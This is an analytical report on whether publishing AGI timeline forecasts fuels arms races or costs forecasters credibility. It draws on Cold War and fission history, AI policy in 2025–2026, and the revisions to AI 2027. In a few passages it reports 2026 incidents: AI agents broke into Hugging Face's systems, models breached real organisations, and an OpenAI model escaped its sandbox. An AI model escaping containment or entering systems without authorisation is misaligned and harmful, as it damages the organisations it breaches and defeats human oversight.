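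These models assume that leaders judge their own interests correctly, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that they may not. Advocates of racing think each side does better by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates believe, and that one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. A public warning that started a race could therefore leave the public knowing less.

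### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while the United States had 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

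Loud, false claims about Soviet missile progress helped to start an arms race, and people who fear publicity can cite this in their favor. But people kept believing the claims because the Soviet Union kept its real numbers secret. Accurate information would have reassured the Americans, though it might not have stopped them, since they went on to build more than a thousand missiles by 1965, well after they had learned the truth.

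True information started a race in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and everyone could see that it worked. President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, gave the delayed American satellite programme priority, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as their example of public information about a close race. Sputnik was a finished product, so its launch is better evidence about the effects of releasing a powerful AI model than about the effects of publishing a forecast.

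### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest historical case to a published AI timeline began in 1981, when Japan announced a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. In a 1983 book, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might come to dominate the industry. The same year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade on machine intelligence and the hardware for it. Britain also set up a programme. Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing the machines its planners had described, and the American programme also fell far short of its goals.

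Here governments spent heavily because of a rival's published ambition, years before anyone could show it was achievable. Publicity was probably not the only cause. Japanese companies were already beating American ones in cars and memory chips. Officials at DARPA also had their own reasons for wanting a larger computing budget, so Japan may have given them an argument for something they already planned.

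The race also did little of the harm that advocates of restraint fear, because nobody knew how to build such machines, even with the extra money. A similar programme in 2026 would start with methods that work.

### Fission research and Einstein's letter

In early 1939 physicists discovered that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use this to make a bomb. He asked colleagues in America and France not to publish measurements of how many neutrons each split released, because those would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. Within days of the group's April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive.

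Joliot-Curie's measurement was equivalent to timeline reasoning, because it gave other scientists evidence that a bomb was feasible. The episode supports the fear that publishing such evidence alerts rivals. It also shows how easily voluntary secrecy fails, since one group's refusal to keep quiet was enough to end it.

American physicists tried again in 1940, with a committee that asked journals to delay sensitive papers, and this worked better. One withheld result concerned graphite, a cheap material that can slow neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and relied on scarce heavy water, although historians disagree about how much this mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Unlike the rival in the Space Shuttle story, who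 looked for a secret that didn't exist, Flyorov had correctly inferred a real one from the missing papers.

Szilard also wanted the American government to know. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that extremely powerful bombs might become possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided $6,000 for research materials.

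Einstein's warning led to a small committee. The Manhattan Project came after scientists had worked out much more, and their detailed evidence helped to bring it about. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long a bomb would take. By 1944 the project's total cost had reached 0.4% of American GDP.

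This case counts against telling governments privately. Only a small circle knew of Einstein's letter, and its readers prepared for a German bomb by building an American one. Secrecy on both sides kept Einstein from knowing that the Germans would fail. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known.

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was its top recommendation that year, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

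Aschenbrenner had published *Situational Awareness*, which predicted a government AGI project, five months earlier, and some people worried about AI safety thought he had probably influenced the commission. No public document appears to establish this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report on how such a programme might work, cites the commission, a post by Ivanka Trump and *Situational Awareness* next to each other. Its footnotes show that people interested in a national project were reading both the commission's work and *Situational Awareness*, but not what the commissioners had read before they made their recommendation.

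The commissioners could easily have reached it without him, since Congress created the commission to study competition with China. In an introduction to an interview with two of its members, Axios (2025) described "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China". The comparison with the atomic bomb is also an obvious one to make, and Altman had used it in his first email to Musk in 2015. (Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, doubted that a project to make a few bombs was a good model for building AGI.)

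The commission lacked evidence that China was racing to AGI, though one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the sections recommending that America race to build it. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its targets described an industry worth about 1 trillion yuan and did not mention a decisive superintelligence.

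A reply that Obsolete reprinted gives the 2024 impressions of Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had talked to officials, investors and researchers in China. He found little interest in an AI arms race there, partly because people were confident that China could catch up quickly once somebody else had shown how. These are only one visitor's impressions, but if he was right, an American crash programme at that time might have started a race that its supporters thought was already under way.

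Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, drew the opposite lesson from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model surprised many Americans in early 2025. He said he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume this, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek's success made some caution reasonable. But a lack of evidence can't reassure an official who always assumes hidden progress, and the Air Force made this kind of mistake about missiles.

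American politicians also cite the race with China in arguments that don't involve AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies invoke it to oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should beat China through innovation instead of burdening developers with "European-style regulations". That argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. Publicity about short timelines may have made such arguments more urgent, but the people making them had other reasons to race.

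### What officials took from the warnings

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior American official known to have read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had discussed the scenario with the columnist Ross Douthat on the podcast Interesting Times, and Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

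Readers disagreed about what this meant. One thought *AI 2027* had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously, since he immediately thought of the race. Another thought it was an immensely good result that a vice president treated a pause as conceivable at all. The second reader is right that Vance heard the warning. Karnofsky feared that listeners would remember only that AI is powerful, but Vance also understood that people might lose control of it, although he didn't conclude that America should stop.

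Vance's later statements also show that an official can be sincerely uneasy about AI without wanting to restrict the companies that make it. In September 2026 he said on a Christian podcast that there was "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). The same month he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

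Anthropic has used short timelines to argue for both preparation and competition. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. As preparation, it recommended that the government learn to test models for national security threats. It also recommended stricter chip export controls and 50 gigawatts of new electricity for AI by 2027, which would help America stay ahead. An official who accepted the forecast could have followed either kind of advice without the other.

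In 2025, a member of the campaign group ControlAI published a more encouraging account of briefing over 70 British parliamentarians about the danger of extinction from AI. Few of them had known much about it, and some went on to support the group's campaign publicly. This shows that legislators can hear the warning without demanding that Britain build superintelligence. But the account comes from a campaigner, the politicians had agreed to a meeting, and they heard a case for regulation along with the warning. A bare claim that AGI is near might have affected them differently.

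Britain had also founded what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, after a year of public warnings about extinction. This was clearly preparation, but ChatGPT had been released a year earlier, so here too the warnings coincided with a new product.

### Survey experiments

Politicians may respond to voters even if a forecast doesn't change their own minds. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults to test how a forecast's date affects voters, as UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different date for each group. A control group read no forecast.

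| What Menon and Zhang measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Worry about job loss, nearer dates compared with later ones | No general increase |
| Worry about technological unemployment, all three forecasts together compared with none | Higher |
| Support for universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining | No clear change |

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, when the forecasts were taken separately, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. It suggests that people may have found this forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

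This is the most direct evidence on whether naming a nearer year creates public pressure, and it suggests that the effect is small or absent. The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly, but a difference of 3 could easily be missed. Each person also read a short text only once, whereas voters might hear a warning many times from people they trust.

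The forecasts were about jobs, so the experiment provides little evidence about support for a race with China or a treaty to prevent one. In a more relevant but informal experiment, some participants read a scenario of conflict over AI in which national security advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. They put the chance that the United States and China would pause AI development together within 100 years at 19%, compared with 13% among people who hadn't read it. They also gave higher chances for three other kinds of cooperation, but 38% said they would authorise the strike. A frightening story may therefore make people think cooperation is more likely and still leave many of them willing to use force.

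Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that voters respond to more than a forecast. The consultancy Engagious had conservative and liberal men and women react to messages about AI as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a successful argument for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then described how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the enclosed environment meant to contain it, and hacked other organisations, before turning to future catastrophes. Because people heard all three parts, the result can't show how much the discussion of future catastrophes added.

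### Government conduct in 2026

American states had begun to regulate AI before that year's warnings. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The same month, President Trump, who wanted a single light national policy, ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. State and federal officials had heard much the same forecasts, but some states were preparing while the federal government was trying to reduce regulation of AI companies.

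US relations with China improved in 2026. Official talks on AI resumed in May for the first time since 2024. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. This suggests that warnings about AGI don't always push rivals into a race. But talking doesn't require either side to slow down, and Trump refused to slow American development.

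On 29 September Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents where the law allows it. He and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then signed a one-page safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with companies over regulating them.

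The accord became more specific after officials met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027, they agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance, the same article reports. They would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. No law compels them to do any of this. The accord is a form of preparation that slows America very little, so a government that mainly wanted to win a race could sign it too.

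It is hard to say how much of this resulted from warnings about timelines. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached real organisations. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the accord followed about two weeks later. AI models had also become much more capable that year. Any of these developments could have influenced the officials who signed the accord, and the warnings drew on the break-ins.

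The break-ins and Amodei's essay cannot have prompted the laws in California and New York or the resumption of talks with China in May, because the laws and the talks came first. Older warnings, including those of 2023 and *AI 2027*, could have contributed to all three.

The wording of the agreements also indicates that the break-ins probably shaped what the governments agreed to. The companies promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes what happened at Hugging Face. The channel with China is for incidents. Someone who feared only that AGI would arrive in 2028 might have asked instead for limits on training or a plan for mass unemployment. Trump's term "Super Intelligence", however, comes from the forecasters' vocabulary.

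Forecasts may still have affected how officials interpreted the break-ins. Someone who had never heard of AI escaping human control could have treated the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary hacking case. Vance had read a detailed story about such an escape more than a year earlier. Records of officials' conversations in July and August would show whether they connected the break-ins to the forecasts, but governments usually keep such records secret for decades.

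## Naming a year, and what a missed date costs

A warning can also fail because people no longer believe the person giving it. Some people who think AI is dangerous object to public dates for this reason, regardless of how dates affect the speed of development. If the named year passes without the predicted event, the public may ignore the next warning, which could be correct.

In 2023, when prominent scientists and company heads were starting to warn that AI could cause extinction, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum considered how such warnings could backfire. The writer thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had spoken up would look foolish just as the real danger approached. One reader replied that AI would keep doing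 impressive things, so few people would think anyone had cried wolf. Another answered that people who benefit from a technology and see no disaster will conclude that it is safe. It isn't 2028 yet, but the first reader's prediction has held up better so far, since governments were taking superintelligence more seriously in 2026 than in 2023.

### Yudkowsky's objection to years

Yudkowsky objects to naming years even in private. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his 2021 reply to Cotra's report, he called it cognitively harmful and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be stupider than the intuitions behind them. In the 2025 LessWrong discussion about Open Philanthropy, he summed up that reply as saying that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, that her premises were false, and that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her dates were too late. He had long been telling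 people to stop "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs".

People who treat timelines as hazardous information worry instead that a rival might learn something true from Ana's "even odds by 2030", so they would let her share it with three trusted friends. On Yudkowsky's view, the number contains very little knowledge, and her friends may start planning around 2030 as though somebody had discovered it. Ana could make the same mistake even if she only wrote the number in her diary.

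Other participants thought Yudkowsky had given dates anyway. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, in about September 2028. One participant took the bet and the tweet to imply a median between 2028 and 2030, and said joking predictions shouldn't get credit over hundred-page reports.

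Yudkowsky is right that a precise number can hide ignorance. But people who hear alarming remarks will guess at a date even if he doesn't give one, and he can disown any guess that turns out wrong. Cotra published her median with her reasoning, so he could attack her premises in detail.

### The dispute over the title "AI 2027"

In that discussion, Yudkowsky also complained about credibility. When he saw the title *AI 2027*, he thought its authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027" to look like prophets, and that more cooperative people would suffer for it. He hadn't told them because he didn't expect it to have any effect.

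Kokotajlo was fairly confident that it would have. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, before it had a title, and Kokotajlo remembered arguing for *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. He then checked a team survey and found he had ranked that title third, behind *What 2027 Looks Like* and *Crunchtime 2027*. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than *AI 2027*. He had wanted the year in the title because the project continued *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 post about the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credited that post with getting nearly everything right. Even the web address the team had proposed for *What Superintelligence Looks Like* contained "2027".

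A participant who had influenced the project defended the authors, arguing that anyone who believes AGI is that close should say so loudly, so that others can respond with the right urgency and the forecaster can stand corrected if it doesn't happen. On this argument, some of the lost credibility that Yudkowsky feared is a benefit, because people should trust a forecaster less after a bad forecast. That holds only if people judge her by what she actually predicted.

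Another participant doubted that the title mattered much. If AI looks extraordinary by the end of 2027, they argued, nobody will care that the scenario was a little early. If it looks like an ordinary technology, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have protected its authors' credibility.

### What the authors predicted and what readers heard

When the team began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reconstructs this history. A footnote on the scenario's front page hinted at the gap, and the Astral Codex Ten post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

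Someone on LessWrong later asked Kokotajlo whether he had believed in such a short timeline or had picked a year close enough to frighten people. He answered that he had believed it. The questioner still worried that a scenario about 2027 would leave most people expecting disaster that year, because they thought most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as something that either won't happen or certainly will.

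How much a quiet 2027 should damage a forecaster depends on the probability she gave. Suppose you think it equally likely that she is reliable or an alarmist, and that if she is an alarmist the true chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 2%. If 2027 then ends without AGI, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Her stated chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Chance of a quiet 2027 if she is reliable | Chance if she is an alarmist | Your trust in her afterwards |
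|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 78% | 98% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 98% | 9% |

Someone who gave a 22% chance of a prediction coming true by a certain year should lose very little credibility if it doesn't. But a reader who saw only the title may remember her as having said 90%, and will then trust her far less than she deserves.

Readers may also mistake one group's forecast for everybody's. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* had their own websites and reached many more people than forecasts with later dates did. One LessWrong participant argued that early dates deserve the emphasis because a world where AGI comes soon is the one that needs action now. Another replied that surprising forecasts spread because they are surprising, so they are unlikely to get the amount of attention that good planning would give them. The first participant wanted somebody to write an equally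 vivid scenario with a longer timeline.

### The revisions and the headlines

The authors' medians moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
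| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These changes are small compared with Kokotajlo's earlier ones. In 2018 his answers on Metaculus implied a median of about 2070, and during 2020 he moved from about 2050 to 2030.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the move to later dates. The *Guardian*'s story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", with autonomous coding now likely in the early 2030s instead of 2027 and superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer", and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) treated the scenario as a prediction with a deadline.

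Lifland and colleagues objected to two comparisons in this coverage. The newspapers had compared the year the authors once considered most likely with a new figure closer to a median, which made the change look larger. Several had also attributed the dates on the group's forecasting website to Kokotajlo, although the site showed results from Lifland's assumptions by default. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could take over coding was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a slightly harder coding milestone had been 2030. Readers of the headlines would have thought the forecast had slipped by about five years, but Lifland's had slipped by roughly two.

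The *Guardian*'s story did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently.

On 2 April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts back towards earlier dates, bringing Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. METR's newest measurements showed faster progress than they had assumed, and coding agents had become much more useful. Kokotajlo had also thought an AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% success before it could take over coding, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he now thought one-year tasks would be enough. Anybody could look up the evidence for the first two reasons, but the third rests on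 Kokotajlo's judgement.

They subtitled the update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, and the group felt somewhat more confident in them. Anyone who read only the January headlines, which treated 2027 as a failed prediction a year before it began, would have missed all of this.

### How the authors graded themselves

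In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened, and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months of progress would take about 32 months, so this period would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

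| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| A lead of three to nine months for one company | Probably two months at most |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, is more favorable and calls the forecast remarkably close. It gives 80% for the same model on the coding test in August and 82% for a newer one in September. The two reviews probably used different versions of the score, since companies often publish a higher figure for a model that gets several attempts at each problem.

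The total also depends on the averaging method. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% of the predicted pace, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average the categories. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70 to 90% of what they had predicted. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise. The Chinese government also didn't seem to have brought its AI companies together, which it does in the scenario in mid-2026.

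The weakness of this kind of grade is that a slow pace alone never refutes the scenario. If reality runs at 65% or even 40% of the scenario's speed, the authors can push the dates back and keep the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland do allow for a different kind of failure, in which events take another direction, and the missing Chinese consolidation is a small example.

### Officials who declared the warnings wrong

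In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described how quickly the industry changed its tone. In January Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and by summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, called AGI overhyped. On 11 August *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that Sacks had publicly argued against the pessimists.

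Sriram Krishnan, another senior White House adviser, went further in the weeks after the launch. He wrote on Twitter that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes and disputes the post. Zvi compared Krishnan to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great war is growing and concludes in 1911 that there was nothing to fear. He thought the post would be reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but he thought officials were using it to plan as though AGI were decades away.

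Almost nobody's median forecast was 2025, so the dates in the best-known forecasts had not yet passed. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was also in line with the trend METR had been measuring. Transformer expected the launch's worst effect to be a false sense of security among people like Sacks. In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi had similarly worried that one clumsy release would persuade Washington that progress had stopped.

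Some dated predictions did fail that year. Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as mostly false. In March, Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Zvi had expected him to be wrong, but treated the miss more carefully than Krishnan did GPT-5. He gave less weight to Anthropic's later projections, mainly those about how fast people would adopt AI, because he thought Amodei had misjudged adoption more than ability.

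Krishnan later helped write the December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*. His dismissal of the warnings fits that policy, but an official who wanted light regulation didn't need a missed date to justify it. The dismissal also didn't bind the administration for long, since Trump signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" thirteen months after GPT-5.

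Companies can also avoid the embarrassment by saying less in public. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman was dropping the term AGI to escape regulation, and that it was smarter for companies to "just talk about AGI in private with their investors". If he is right, investors would still hear companies' forecasts, but voters and officials would hear less about them.

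### Campaigning without a date

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks activists should talk about timelines much less. She wants an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. In her view, the danger has for years been high and close enough to justify a pause, so a forecast that moves from 2029 to 2031 doesn't change what she asks politicians to do. She thinks dates frighten newcomers without helping them act, and lead everyone else to quibble over the forecast.

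She also thinks dates lead people to plan badly. She has seen them abandon projects that would do most good in 2029 for quicker and worse ones, as though work counted only if they finished it before the median. The forecaster from the start of the report gives 22% to AGI by the end of 2027 and has a median at the end of 2029. On that forecast, a project that finishes at the end of 2029 and is worth 10 points if it beats AGI has an expected value of 5. A rushed project that finishes at the end of 2027 and is worth 4 points on the same condition has an expected value of 0.78 × 4, or about 3.1. The slower project is better, even though it has only an even chance of finishing in time.

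Someone who disagreed with Elmore replied that most people who will make the important decisions don't yet believe that powerful AI could arrive within ten years. Forecasts backed by evidence had helped persuade some of these decision-makers, including people in governments. A definite forecast can also rouse listeners who think of AGI as vaguely inevitable and beyond their control.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between these two in remarks that Zvi quotes. He thinks a median forecast of 15 years calls for much the same actions as one of six years, but he would change strategy substantially if the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. Elmore's campaign therefore doesn't need to name a year, but it still needs some claim about time, because a politician who was certain AGI was 60 years off would have little reason to vote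 for a pause now.

### False alarms in other fields

Weather researchers have studied whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, and their results are mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with higher false alarm rates. But a county's actual rate did not predict what its residents believed the rate to be, so it is unclear how the false alarms changed their behaviour.

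*Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports a more reassuring result. It studied coastal residents after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolinas in the summer of 1996, and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated.

*AI 2027* can miss its year only once, so the hurricane study seems a closer comparison than tornado warnings, which come often enough for people to learn from a long record. The hurricane study suggests that one miss may do little harm if people can see the next danger for themselves. But an AGI forecast is harder to check than a storm on a weather map, and political opponents have a motive to keep reminding the public of a miss. A LessWrong commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* predicted that the movement could deservedly lose credibility if today's language models don't become superintelligent,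 but doubted that credibility works this way, since it often doesn't elsewhere.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment relevant to how to phrase a warning. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the recommendations. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the recommendations.

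### Statements that cost less when they miss

A forecaster can apply this by publishing a probability for each year, together with a definition of what she is forecasting. If she gave 18% to 2027 and it passes quietly, she can point to the 82%. She will still lose some credibility with people who remember only the largest number, so it helps to keep that number out of the title. (The *AI 2027* team invited suggestions for naming its next scenario. In 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which at least has a more distant year.)

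She can also say in advance what would change her mind. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo listed the measures they would watch that year, including how much AI speeds up research, company revenues and the length of coding tasks AI can complete. They wrote that at the scenario's speed, AI should complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's best result in May was just over three hours. Reaching 120 hours from there takes about 5.3 doublings, or 21 months at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling. AI progress would therefore have had to accelerate sharply to match the scenario. But they had expected such long tasks to become difficult to measure, and they doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of the year whether the scenario's takeoff would begin in 2027.

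Since August 2026 the group has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If a forecast persuades a government to slow AI down, missing the date would not count as a failure. But the condition also gives forecasters an excuse, because almost any year will contain some delay they could blame. They could limit this by stating beforehand which delays count, such as a law that halts large training runs for six months, and how far each would move the date.

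The LessWrong commenter who doubted the usual story about credibility suggested spreading the risk across people. If a prominent person said publicly that AGI was probably decades away but would be extremely dangerous when it came, and 2027 then passed uneventfully, at least one well-known critic would have a good record. In a discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, another commenter wanted AI safety advocates to return to stressing their uncertainty while still defending the value of the work, but wondered whether this would leave them with too little influence if AGI does arrive soon.
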